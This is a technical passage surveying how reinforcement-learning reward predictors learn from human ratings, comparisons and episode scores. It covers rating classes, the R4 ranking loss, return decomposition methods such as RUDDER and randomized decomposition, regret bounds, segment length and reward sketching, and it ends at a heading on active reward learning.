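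This is surprising at first, because anyone who knows two totals also knows which is larger. Christiano and colleagues think the likely reason is that rewards in the robot tasks vary greatly in size, which makes the regression harder. Suppose two clips from early in training have totals of 1 and 2, and a later one has a total of 300. A 5% error on the later clip adds 15² = 225 to the squared loss, while swapping the totals of the two early clips adds only 2. Training therefore mostly reduces errors on large totals, and the predictor may never learn which of the two early clips was better. With comparisons, that pair counts as much as any other. In the Atari games, the researchers had clipped the rewards so that in effect only their sign mattered, and this difficulty did not arise.

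The scripted scorer never made a mistake, so the test does not measure how consistently people score. It also does not settle whether ratings from 1 to 10 would do worse than comparisons, because the squared error on that scale cannot exceed 81 if the predictions stay within it.

### Rating classes with movable boundaries

A grade such as "good" has a place in an order, but no obvious numerical value. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the program find the range of returns that each grade covers. It first rescales the predicted returns so that the lowest among the rated segments becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then divides this scale into n classes with boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁, and so on up to B_n = 1. For a segment with rescaled return R, the probability that a person puts it in class i is proportional to

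exp(−k(R − B_i)(R − B_(i+1)))

The product in the exponent is negative if R lies between the two boundaries and positive if it lies outside them, so the class that contains R gets the highest probability. A larger k represents more reliable ratings. As with comparisons, the loss is −log of the probability of the grade the person gave.

Suppose there are three grades, "bad", "ok" and "good", with inner boundaries at 0.4 and 0.7, and k = 30. A segment with a rescaled return of 0.5 has an 11% chance of being rated "bad", an 87% chance of "ok" and a 2% chance of "good".

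The program sets the boundaries between grades to match how often the person gave each grade. If a person has rated ten segments and called four bad, three ok and three good, the first boundary lies halfway between the fourth- and fifth-lowest predicted returns, and the second halfway between the seventh and eighth. A strict person who calls eight of the ten bad gets a wider "bad" class, so the predictor does not have to learn that this person's grades are low.

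In a test by White and colleagues, one of the researchers rated segments of a running, cheetah-like robot using every number of grades from two to eight. Three to seven grades gave better results than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to give each grade a clear meaning when there are many, and so use them less consistently. The exact range is uncertain because the test had only one expert rater and three runs per setting.

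Grades can also be very unevenly distributed. An untrained robot mostly falls over, so a person may give hundreds of low grades before the first high one. White and colleagues expect this imbalance to harm the predictor. People may also tire or change their standards during a long session. The loss contains no information about which of two "good" segments is better, so the predictor may be less precise than one trained on comparisons.

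### Turning scores into pairs

Scores can be turned into comparisons by treating the higher-scored of two episodes as the preferred one. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ask a person to score complete episodes from 0 to 10 and then form pairs from all the scores collected so far. There are up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n scores, so 50 scores give up to 1,225. They train the predictor on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, which avoids fitting the size of the scores directly.

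The 1,225 pairs still come from only 50 judgements. If one episode's score is badly wrong, it skews all 49 pairs that include that episode in the same direction. Independent comparisons would not share errors this way, so the pairs give the program less information from the person than 1,225 independent comparisons would.

To limit the damage from wrong scores, Liu and colleagues soften the labels. A normal label is 1 for the preferred episode and 0 for the other. They replace the 1 by

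label = 1 − 1 / (2(gap + λ)²)

where the gap is the difference between the two scores and λ is a constant that they set to 2. For scores of 8 and 3, the label is 1 − 1/98, or about 0.99. For scores of 6 and 5.5 it is 1 − 1/12.5 = 0.92.

With λ = 2, Liu and colleagues' formula gives a label of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 even when the gap between two scores is close to zero, although they describe the label as approaching 0.5 when the scores are similar. The last column of the table shows the difference in predicted returns at which the Bradley–Terry probability matches the label at λ = 2.

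| Scores | Label with λ = 1 | Label with λ = 2 | Matching difference in predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 3 | 0.986 | 0.990 | 4.6 |
| 6 and 5.5 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 2.4 |
| Almost equal | 0.500 | 0.875 | 1.9 |

A negligible difference in score therefore requires more than 40% of the separation required for a five-point difference. Even if a person hesitates between 6 and 6.1, the program treats the choice as fairly strong evidence. A value of λ just above 1 would come much closer to the behaviour that Liu and colleagues describe.

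Two other parts of the method deal with inconsistent scoring. When a person scores a new episode, the interface shows the most relevant earlier episodes with their scores, which the person can correct. The program also selects high-scoring episodes more often when it forms pairs, so that the predictor is trained to compare good behaviour with many kinds of worse behaviour.

### Classification and regression together

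The loss for rating classes partly reflects the order of the grades, because the class probabilities depend on where the predicted return lies on an ordered scale. In the example with three grades, a segment that a person rated "bad" adds 2.2 to the loss if its predicted return is 0.5, in the "ok" range, and 12.2 if it is 0.85, well into the "good" range. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, argue that the loss ignores this order, although a rating of 3 should count as closer to 4 than to 1. Their criticism is true of a general classifier but only partly true of this loss.

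Their method adds a regression on the ratings. To get a target return from each rating, the program sums the rating over the steps of the segment, halves the sum, adds 1 and takes the logarithm. Wu and colleagues chose the logarithm to keep training stable when most early segments have low ratings, but it also spaces the targets unevenly. If ratings run from 0 to 3 and the sum has 50 terms, the targets are 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3. The gap between the two lowest ratings is then about eight times as large as the gap between the two highest, whether or not the rater intended that.

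The combined loss is

L_class / (2a²) + log a + L_reg / (2b²) + log b

L_class is the loss for rating classes and L_reg is the squared error of the regression. The program learns a and b along with the predictor. For a fixed L_class, the best value of a² is L_class itself, so its weight becomes 1/(2 × L_class), and the same holds for b and L_reg. Losses of 1 and 4, for example, give weights of 1/2 and 1/8. Wu and colleagues interpret the weights as the model's confidence in each part, but the weights also depend on the units of each loss.

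In tests on six simulated control tasks, the combined loss usually did better than either loss alone or a fixed equal weighting, which supports it as a training technique. But a scripted scorer supplied all 2,000 ratings in each run, so the tests provide no evidence for the idea behind the loss, that people both classify and measure when they rate.

### Ranking one episode from each class

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, use only the order of the grades. Their method, R4, takes one episode from each rating class at random, calculates the predicted returns and ranks the episodes from 0 for the lowest to n − 1 for the highest. The loss is the average squared difference between each episode's rank and its grade. In their example, a person gave three episodes the grades 1, 2 and 0, but the predictor ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss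 is

[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 2/3

and it falls to zero once the first and third episodes change places.

Ordinary ranks would make training difficult because a small change in the predictor usually leaves every rank unchanged, so the program has no direction in which to adjust the parameters. R4 uses soft ranks, which change gradually with the predicted returns. For example, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 might have soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 instead of 1, 0 and 2. The program draws 64 such groups of episodes for each update because a single group would give an unreliable direction.

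R4 needs no boundaries between the classes, and it allows episodes with the same grade to have very different returns. Kharyal and colleagues object that the loss of White and colleagues instead draws all the returns in a class towards its midpoint. In the earlier example with three grades, this is nearly right for "ok", whose probability is highest at 0.54, close to the midpoint of 0.55. The probability of "bad" is highest at 0, so the loss draws every bad segment towards the worst one. In both cases the loss penalizes a predictor for giving different returns to segments with the same grade, even when the differences are real, so it can reject the reward that the person has in mind.

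Because the classes have no fixed boundaries, people can also add or merge them during training. Early on, when nearly all behaviour is poor, several low classes help distinguish a robot that falls at once from one that takes a step first. Once better episodes appear, the program can merge these low classes into one.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4's loss has exactly the right set of solutions under three assumptions:

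- The person has a fixed reward function in mind and grades without error, so that each grade corresponds to a range of returns.
- The predictor is able to represent that reward function.
- The ranking procedure gives exact ranks.

Under these assumptions, a predictor minimizes the loss if and only if it always gives the higher-graded of two episodes a higher return. Kharyal and colleagues call the set of solutions complete because it contains every reward function that agrees with the grades, and minimal because it contains no others. The proof is that the loss is zero only if each rank equals the corresponding grade, which happens for every possible group of episodes only if the predictor orders all the classes correctly.

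A second theorem relaxes the third assumption. With n classes, the ranks may be off by up to (√(2n) − 2)/(n − 2), which is about 0.45 for three classes and 0.31 for ten. The soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 are off by as much as 0.7, so the theorem would not cover them. With less smoothing, the procedure returned exact ranks in nearly all of the researchers' trials.

The theorem covers only the episodes that people have graded. Many reward functions order 100 graded episodes correctly but differ in how they score the next one or assign credit to individual steps, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them. It rules out fitting the wrong target, but a predictor that satisfies it can still generalize badly.

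Kharyal and colleagues show that, if grades contain errors, the loss is lowest when each episode's rank equals its average grade. Episodes are therefore still ranked correctly if better ones get higher grades on average. Suppose a person gives a good episode a 2 in 60% of cases, a 1 in 20% and a 0 in 20%. Its average is 1.4, still above a middling episode that always gets a 1. Errors that consistently favour worse behaviour, such as higher grades for fast but uncontrolled movement, would reverse the order. The calculation leaves out the effect of wrong grades on which episodes the program draws from each class.

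#### Ratings from eight people

Kharyal and colleagues then collected ratings from eight people, at least six of whom worked in computing, including three in reinforcement learning. Seven rated clips of Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. They could replay or skip clips and choose their own rating scale, which they could extend downwards if they saw something worse than their lowest grade. Written instructions explained the task and ranked typical behaviours, for example several hops above one hop, and one hop above an immediate fall. The researchers trained the predictors on 100 ratings from each person for each task.

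The participants used between 4 and 12 grades, and some gave a particular grade to only one clip. They often gave different grades to clips with similar benchmark returns, which a scripted scorer would not do. R4 handled these varied ratings better than the loss of White and colleagues did, and its agents reached significantly higher benchmark returns in both tasks. The study did not include predictors trained on human comparisons, so it gives no direct evidence on whether ratings are better feedback than comparisons.

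The participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. This average covers at most five people, because the researchers introduced the questionnaire partway through the study and the first three participants did not fill it in. The participants spent about an hour on the study, which is too short to show how tiring the work would be over a day.

### Scores or comparisons

The best argument for scores is that they give absolute information. If a person compares two clips and the robot falls over in both, they can only choose the less bad fall or call them equal, and the program can't learn that both were poor. It can learn this if the person gives each clip a score of 1. A score also places an episode in relation to all the others that the same person has scored. A comparison without ties has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information, while a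 rating with six classes can carry up to 2.6 bits.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found it much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to score them, especially in the robot tasks. They reported this from experience and did not measure it. Someone who gives a robot's first clumsy step a 7 has little room left on the scale when it starts to run. A comparison does not depend on what the person remembers of earlier clips.

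The best direct evidence on how people handle the two tasks comes from a study by White and colleagues. Twenty non-experts each spent 30 minutes rating clips of one or two seconds and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. They gave 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, so a comparison took about 60% longer. For the cheetah-like robot it took more than twice as long, mainly because the two clips often looked alike. Participants found comparing more demanding and frustrating, but they were evenly divided on which method they preferred. Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better.

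These results favour ratings less clearly than the speed suggests. Each comparison involved two clips, so the participants got through about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating. They also had only two grades to choose from, so a rating, like a comparison, carried no more than one bit. The study shows that people can sort clips into good and bad quickly and usefully. But the argument that ratings provide richer information depends on non-experts using a finer scale consistently, which the study did not test.

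The choice also matters when several people give feedback. In the ratings that Kharyal and colleagues collected, a 3 could be near the top of one person's scale and in the lower third of another's, so a regression on the pooled numbers would treat differences between people as differences between episodes. A program can avoid this by pairing only scores from the same person and training on the pairs. This loses the absolute information but keeps the speed of scoring one clip at a time.

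### Other kinds of feedback

People can also show the agent what to do or describe what they like. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained predictors on six kinds of simulated feedback in ten tasks, including robot locomotion and driving:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two segments
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections, which replace a segment with a better one
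- descriptions, which give a value to a group of similar states and actions
- comparisons of two such groups

The program fitted all six types of feedback using two of the losses already described. It used least squares for ratings and descriptions, and the Bradley–Terry loss for the rest, treating a correction as preferred to the original segment and a demonstration as preferred to random behaviour.

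With error-free feedback, agents trained with descriptions or comparisons of descriptions generally performed best, although demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. In three tasks, agents trained with some kinds of feedback matched an expert trained on the true reward. In other tasks, including those with the swimming robot and a four-legged robot, the agents did clearly worse than the expert.

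Descriptions succeeded partly because the feedback was simulated. The program grouped similar states and actions and reported each group's average true reward, which amounts to giving the predictor a reward for single steps. A person would have to put a value on thousands of combinations of joint angles and torques. Each predictor also learned from 10,000 segments or groups, far more than the few scores a person can usually give. At 14 ratings a minute, a person would need about 12 hours to rate that many segments.

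Metz and colleagues also combined predictors for different kinds of feedback into an ensemble, reasoning that each kind may have its own typical errors, which another could correct. White and colleagues suggest a simpler mixture, which they did not test. People would first rate single clips, which quickly separates good behaviour from bad, and later compare clips with the same rating to refine the predictor.

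## Dividing one episode score among time steps

Return decomposition means finding per-step rewards whose sum matches the score a person gave the whole episode. The person doesn't score individual steps, but fitting the sums to the episode scores by least squares can often recover each step's value when the episodes contain different mixtures of steps.

### How sums can determine single rewards

Suppose a walking robot's episodes last ten steps and the predictor has the form

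reward = a × forward + b × upright

On each step, "forward" is 1 if the robot moves forward and "upright" is 1 if it is on its feet. Otherwise, each is 0. A person has scored three episodes.

| Episode | Forward steps | Upright steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 4.5 |

A has six more forward steps than B and scores 3 points more, so a = 0.5. The eight forward steps in A account for 4 points, which leaves 3 points for the ten upright steps, so b = 0.3. Episode C fits these values, since 6 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.5. The predictor can give the robot a reward of 0.8 for a step forward on its feet, 0.3 for standing still and 0 for lying on the ground.

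This answer depends on episode C, the only one with a fall. Suppose the person had scored only A and B, and the predictor also added a constant c on every step. Both scores fit exactly whenever a = 0.5 and b + c = 0.3. One solution is b = 0.3 and c = 0, as before. Another is b = 0 and c = 0.3, which gives a robot on the ground the same reward as one that stands. With b = −0.2 and c = 0.5, a robot on the ground gets more reward than one that stands. If the robot stays upright in every scored episode, the value of being upright can't be separated from a constant, so the predictor does not learn that falling is bad. Penalizing large weights, a common remedy, would give b = c = 0.15 here, so a fall would lower the reward by half as much as it should.

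A neural network can fit the same episode scores with many different per-step rewards. Fifty scored episodes of Walker2D give it 50 totals for 50,000 steps, and any change in the rewards that sums to zero within each scored episode does not change the loss. If the robot always crouches before it pushes off, for example, the network can move reward from the push to the crouch without changing any total. An agent trained on that reward might crouch repeatedly and never push off. Ren, Guo and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021), and note that some rewards fit the scores well but give the policy little guidance.

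Some of the alternative reward functions that fit the episode scores may even speed up learning. Christiano and colleagues suggest that their predictors gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before high reward, which would let an agent learn faster than it would from the benchmark reward. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose one of the many reward functions that fit.

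### Equal sharing of the return

The simplest choice is to give every step in an episode the same share of the credit. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, do this and then average over episodes:

r(s, a) = average return of the past episodes that contain action a in state s

This method rescales episode returns so that the worst so far is 0 and the best is 1. An action that helps tends to occur in better episodes, so its average return is higher than that of an action that doesn't help. The method needs no reward network. In a robot task, where states rarely repeat, the program stores each step with its episode's return, and the agent's value network averages over similar steps.

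The table below shows equal sharing for episodes A, B and C, with each score divided by ten and without the rescaling. It assumes that in episode C the robot walks for five steps, falls, slides forward for one step and then lies still for four.

| Kind of step | Number of steps | Correct reward | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, moving forward | 15 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Upright, standing still | 10 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
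| On the ground, sliding forward | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| On the ground, lying still | 4 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

Walking gets the highest average reward, but lying on the ground gets almost as much as standing because it shares the credit for the walking that came before it. More episodes with falls at different times would widen the gap between the averages for lying and standing. Even then, equal sharing would understate the differences between steps, since each step's reward partly reflects the value of the other steps in the episode.

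Gangwani and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need accurate rewards everywhere. In one test, an agent crossed a 50-by-50 grid and received a single reward after 150 steps, equal to the negative of its remaining distance to the goal. Over 15,000 episodes, the per-step rewards became sensible along the diagonal from start to goal but remained inaccurate in the other two corners, which the agent didn't need to visit.

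Gangwani and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and running robots whose benchmark reward arrived as one total at the end of each episode. The SAC algorithm learned nothing useful from these totals. When each total was divided equally among the time steps, SAC learned on every task, and faster than with two methods that train an additional network to supply the reward. Each result averages five random seeds, and one of the two rival methods had no data for three of the tasks. The method has no convergence proof, but Gangwani and colleagues argue informally that each round of training should favour policies with higher returns than the earlier ones.

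### RUDDER

In *RUDDER* (2018), Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues train a network to predict an episode's final return after every step. The reward for a step is the change in this prediction:

reward at step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

The prediction before the first step counts as zero. Suppose a robot walks steadily, finds a better rhythm at step 3 and stumbles at step 5.

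| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted final score | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The rewards add up to the last prediction because the earlier predictions cancel, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping. If the person's score is 2.5, the program adds the missing 0.5 as an extra reward at the end. The agent now loses 4 points when it stumbles, so it does not have to trace a low score back through the rest of the episode.

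Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that dividing an episode's score among its time steps does not change which policies are best, because each episode's total reward stays the same. In the ideal case they describe, each reward equals the change in expected return from one state-action pair to the next. The expected sum of future rewards is then always zero, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone. Potential-based shaping does not achieve this because it keeps the original delayed reward.

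The proof relies on the final correction, which requires the true score. If no person has scored an episode, the program can't calculate the correction, so the total is only as accurate as the prediction. If people score one episode in 200, the guarantee therefore holds only for that episode.

The last step can also get credit that belongs to earlier steps. If the last state shows how far the robot has walked, a network can predict the score from that state alone, and the last step then gets all the credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the network the differences between successive states, which do not contain the accumulated distance. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) describes a second remedy, a loss term that penalizes wrong predictions after every step as well as at the end.

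RUDDER estimates the return at each step and uses the difference between consecutive estimates as the reward. It makes these estimates with an LSTM, a network with a memory that it updates at each step. A network without memory estimates the return afresh from each state, so its errors vary from step to step and appear as false rewards. An LSTM's errors tend to persist from one step to the next, so they largely cancel when RUDDER subtracts one estimate from the next.

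In one test task, an agent on a grid can defuse a bomb and then run away, or run away at once. Defusing the bomb has a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode, but every move towards the bomb carries a small immediate penalty. Over 100 trials at each delay, RUDDER learned the task faster than the standard methods, and its advantage appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. A PPO agent with RUDDER learned faster than one without it in 32 of 52 Atari games and more slowly in the other 20, and it had the higher final score in 29. The gains were clearest in games with long delays between action and reward, such as Bowling. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the LSTM has trouble with very long sequences and that false rewards can still disturb learning.

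Selvakumar compared RUDDER with a method that uses statistical tests to find which parts of the state the agent's actions control, and credits only the steps where those parts change. In a task where one decision at the start determines a return 50 steps later, this method needed 1,532 episodes on average over 20 runs and RUDDER needed 3,327. The task suits such a test because it has two actions and only a few state variables. A walking robot's torques affect nearly all of its joints at nearly every step, so the test would rule out very little.

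### Randomized return decomposition

Fitting a sum directly has a practical cost, since the program must run the predictor on all 1,000 steps of an episode to use a single score. Ren and colleagues instead draw K steps at random and scale up their total. If T is the length of the episode, the estimate of the return is

(T/K) × (sum of the predicted rewards on the K steps)

This estimate is correct on average because every step is equally likely to be drawn. The loss is the squared difference between the score and the estimate.

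The average of this loss is not the same as the loss for the full sum. For any random quantity X, the average of (score − X)² is the squared error of X's mean plus the variance of X. The mean of the estimate is the full predicted return, so

average sampled loss = (score − predicted return)² + T² × V × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

where V is the variance of the predicted rewards within the episode. The second term is a penalty on rewards that differ from step to step.

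Episode A shows the size of the penalty. The correct rewards are 0.8 on eight steps and 0.3 on two. They add up to 7, so the first term is zero, and their variance is 0.04.

| Steps drawn (K) | Average loss of the correct rewards | Average loss of 0.7 on every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When K = 1, the penalty is so strong that the best solution is to share each episode's score equally among its steps, so a step's reward is the average of score/T over the episodes that contain it. The penalty disappears when K = T, leaving only the fit to the sum. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes the choice of K as a trade-off between the complexity of the decomposition and the accuracy of the estimate. Ren and colleagues use K = 64 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which makes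 the penalty about 68 times weaker than at K = 1.

Ren and colleagues tested randomized decomposition on simulated robots that received the sum of their benchmark rewards at the end of each episode, with 30 runs per task. It generally learned faster than equal sharing and RUDDER and reached better policies. They attribute RUDDER's weaker results to the difficulty of predicting returns over long episodes and to its need for fresh episodes from the current policy. Randomized decomposition can reuse old episodes because a step's reward does not depend on which policy took the step.

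Another version subtracts an estimate of the penalty from the loss, so that the predictor fits only the sum. It did worse than the version with the penalty in most tasks. An exact fit is therefore not the best aim when many rewards fit equally well, and a mild preference for rewards spread evenly across time steps seems to exclude some of the bad ones. Too strong a preference also hurt performance. Larger values of K, tested from 1 to 128, usually worked better, but only the cheetah-like robot, whose episodes never end early, clearly benefited from values above 64.

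These experiments are favourable to return decomposition because every episode has a score, and that score is by construction an exact sum of per-step rewards, as the method assumes. With 50 human scores, the network would have far fewer totals to fit, and the choice of penalty would probably matter more.

### What theory guarantees

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, worked out how well an agent can learn from episode totals alone. They make the following assumptions:

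- The task has a finite number of states S and actions A, and every episode lasts H steps.
- Each step's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 whose average depends only on the state and action.
- After every episode, the agent sees the sum of the rewards and the list of states and actions it went through.

The program estimates the average rewards by least squares, with a penalty on large values. The choice of which policy to try next depends on how uncertain these estimates are. One of the algorithms adds random noise to the estimated rewards before it plans, which is called Thompson sampling. The noise is large where the scores provide little information. In the example with only episodes A and B, the noise would sometimes make falling look attractive. The robot would then fall, and the score for that episode would determine the value of b.

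Efroni and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total return the agent loses over K episodes by not yet following the best policy. Their bounds, without constants and logarithmic factors, are as follows.

| Does the agent know how actions change the state? | Method | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Optimistic planning | SAH√K |
| Yes | Thompson sampling | (SA)^(3/2) × H√K |
| No | Thompson sampling plus a bonus for rarely tried actions | S² × A^(3/2) × H^(3/2) × √K |

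The last bound assumes that SA is at least H. All three bounds grow with √K, so the average loss per episode halves each time the number of episodes quadruples, and the agent eventually performs as well as the best policy. The optimistic method has the best bound, but it requires solving an optimization problem that is generally intractable.

The bounds are loose for realistic numbers of scores. An agent can't lose more than H in an episode, so a bound is informative only once it falls below H per episode. The first bound reaches that point after (SA)² episodes. For a small task with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that is 160,000 scored episodes, and the third bound would need about 128 billion. Actual learning may be much faster, since these are worst-case limits. The theory does show that episode totals are enough in principle, if people score every episode and each score is a sum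 over time steps.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) later reduced the main term of the first bound by a factor of √H. Their algorithm begins with a set of policies chosen to make the first scores as informative as possible. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(SAHK).

A robot never returns to exactly the same joint angles, so a list of states is useless for it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead use d known features of each state and action and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If the agent knows how its actions change the state, the regret is about d√(HK), regardless of the number of states. They also cite a 2026 result by Zhuo and colleagues that if the agent sees only the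 total reward and not the states it passed through, the regret grows exponentially with the length of the episode in the worst case, so return decomposition depends on the record of the episode as much as on its score.

### When a score is not a sum

Ren and colleagues list quantities that add up over an episode, such as the distance a robot runs, the time a journey takes and the number of products a factory makes, but people often judge in other ways. Suppose someone scores a ten-step walk by its worst moment and gives 8 to a smooth walk, 3 to a walk with one stumble and 3 to a walk with two equally bad stumbles. The step rewards whose sums best fit these scores are about 0.72 for a normal step and −1.78 for a stumble.

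| Walk | Person's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| No stumble | 8 | 7.2 |
| One stumble | 3 | 4.7 |
| Two stumbles | 3 | 2.2 |

The predictor penalizes the first stumble too little and the second too much. These errors are systematic, so more scores of the same kind will not remove them. An agent trained on this reward may accept one stumble to go slightly faster, although the person thinks a single stumble ruins the walk.

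A score that reflects only the ending is sometimes easier to divide among time steps. If a person scores a robot arm by how close its hand is to a cup at the end, the predictor can reward each step by how much closer it brought the hand. These rewards add up to the total progress, whatever route the hand took. This method requires the predictor's input to show how much closer the hand moved at each step. If the input is only the current position and the predictor rewards being near the cup, an arm that hovers there for a long time and then moves away would get a high total.

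A predictor with a memory can represent more kinds of scores. If the score depends on the worst moment, the predictor could store the worst step so far and give a negative reward only when a step is worse still. The first stumble would then lower the score by 5 points and an equally bad second one would not change it, as in the person's scores. But the policy needs the same memory, because otherwise the agent could get different rewards for the same movement in the same state and be unable to detect why. RUDDER's rewards can depend on the previous step as well as the current one, which is already a longer dependence than many standard algorithms assume.

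*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) uses comparisons between episodes to learn a function that rates whole episodes, then uses that function to learn a per-step reward. The episode function can represent a judgement that is not a sum of per-step scores, but the per-step reward still has to express that judgement step by step. The comparisons come from a fixed rule that applies several criteria in order of priority, so they do not show how well the approach handles human judgement.

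### How long a segment should be

People can also judge segments instead of whole episodes, so each score is divided among fewer steps. Du and colleagues studied the effect of cutting each episode into m equal segments and getting feedback on each.

If the feedback is the numerical sum of the rewards, the number of segments m makes almost no difference to the regret. More segments provide more numbers, but each number covers fewer steps and gives less information about the return of a whole episode, and the two effects cancel. This result assumes that random errors arise at every step and add up, so longer segments have noisier totals. If a person rounds to the nearest whole number, the error is about the same for a two-second clip as for an eight-second one, and the two effects might not cancel.

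The number of segments per episode, m, matters a great deal when the feedback is a thumbs up or thumbs down. Du and colleagues assume that the probability of a thumbs up is 1/(1 + exp(−R)), where R is the total reward of the segment. If the whole episode is one segment, an episode with a total of 10 gets a thumbs up 99.995% of the time and one with a total of 9 gets it 99.988% of the time, so the feedback rarely shows which is better. If each episode is divided into ten segments with equal rewards, the segment totals are 1 and 0.9 and the probabilities are 73% and 71%, which the program can distinguish after a moderate number of answers.

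The regret bound contains the factor exp(H × r_max/(2m)), where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. For 100 steps and a largest reward of 0.5, this factor is about 72 billion for one segment, 148 for five and 3.5 for twenty. Du and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size. In simulations of a task with nine states, the regret fell steeply as the number of segments rose, but with numerical sums it stayed almost constant.

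Unlike this formula, a human judge who sees one good walk after another would probably raise the standard for a thumbs up, which would keep the answers informative even for long episodes. The result is therefore better evidence against fixed pass marks than against long segments themselves.

A program could cut an episode into segments of unequal length, placing the cuts where the behaviour changes, for instance between walking and turning. Liu and colleagues (2026) found little advantage in this for thumbs-up feedback. Once the segment lengths are fixed, the choice of cuts affects their regret bound only through logarithmic factors, and equal lengths give the lowest bound. Their analysis does not consider how easily people can judge the segments, and a person may find it easier to judge one complete turn than the end of one and the beginning of the next.

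Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds, which would be 125 to 250 steps in Walker2D. In the simulated robot tasks, they also trained predictors on the same number of comparisons between single frames, with a script giving the answers. These predictors did much worse than those trained on clips and would have needed significantly more comparisons to match them. A comparison of two clips seems to give the predictor more information because it involves many more states. Any difficulty people have in judging single frames can't explain the gap, since the answers came from the script.

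Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, their evaluation time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose the shortest clips in that proportional range, and the contractors took three to five seconds for an average comparison.

A person watching a short segment may not be able to tell what the rewards within it should be, a problem the theory leaves out by assuming that feedback depends only on those rewards. For example, a clip that ends just before a fall can look like a fast run. Christiano and colleagues suspect that their agent never got past the first level of the Atari game Qbert with human feedback because short clips of the game can be confusing.

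### Asking people for finer labels

Another way to avoid dividing an episode score is to ask people for feedback on particular moments. In TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches the agent act and can press a button at any time to signal approval or disapproval. People react with a delay, so when steps are short, the program spreads each signal over the preceding steps, giving more weight to those whose timing best matches a typical human reaction time. This still divides credit, but over a second or so rather than a whole episode.

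TAMER fits a model that predicts the person's signal for each state and action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal. It does not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone reasoned that people already consider an action's consequences when they approve of it. In their Tetris tests, people trained agents to clear dozens of lines per game within a few games. Algorithms that learned from the game's own score needed far more games, but the best of them eventually played much better.

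TAMER is best suited to tasks that an agent can learn quickly, because the trainer has to watch while the agent learns. Christiano and colleagues make this point when they contrast TAMER's simpler settings with their own.

In reward sketching, people give every frame of a recording a value by drawing a curve. Serkan Cabi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, had people watch videos of a robot arm and draw a curve that rises as the arm gets closer to completing its task. The researchers trained a reward predictor mainly on the order of these values, so that a frame with a clearly higher value should get a higher reward, but the predictor did not have to match the values exactly. They then used it to add rewards to a large store of earlier recordings, most of which nobody had sketched, and trained policies on the result.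 The robot learned to lift and stack objects from camera images.

Sketching is much faster than scoring steps one by one. If sketching an eight-second episode takes twice as long as watching it, a person can sketch 50 episodes, or 50,000 steps, in about 13 minutes. Scoring those steps separately at three seconds each would take almost 42 hours. Because the person draws a smooth line, neighbouring steps get nearly the same value, so the 50,000 values are not independent judgements.

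A sketch also requires a task with visible progress. A person can easily see a hand approach a block but may not be able to say whether the third second of a steady walk is better than the fourth. The curve also drops only when the person notices that something has gone wrong, which may be well after the action that caused it. The agent must still connect the drop to that action, although over a much shorter interval than with one score at the end of the episode.

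## Choosing which episodes to score and learning from the rest

When a person has time to score only 50 of 10,000 episodes, the choice of episodes matters, because the reward predictor can learn things from one scored fall that it can't learn from any number of upright walks. If one episode in 100 shows a particular mistake, a random choice of 50 has about a 60% chance of missing it. A program can instead look for the episodes whose scores would improve the predictor most. It can also train the predictor on the 9,950 unscored episodes, but only by making assumptions about their rewards.

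### Active Reward Learning

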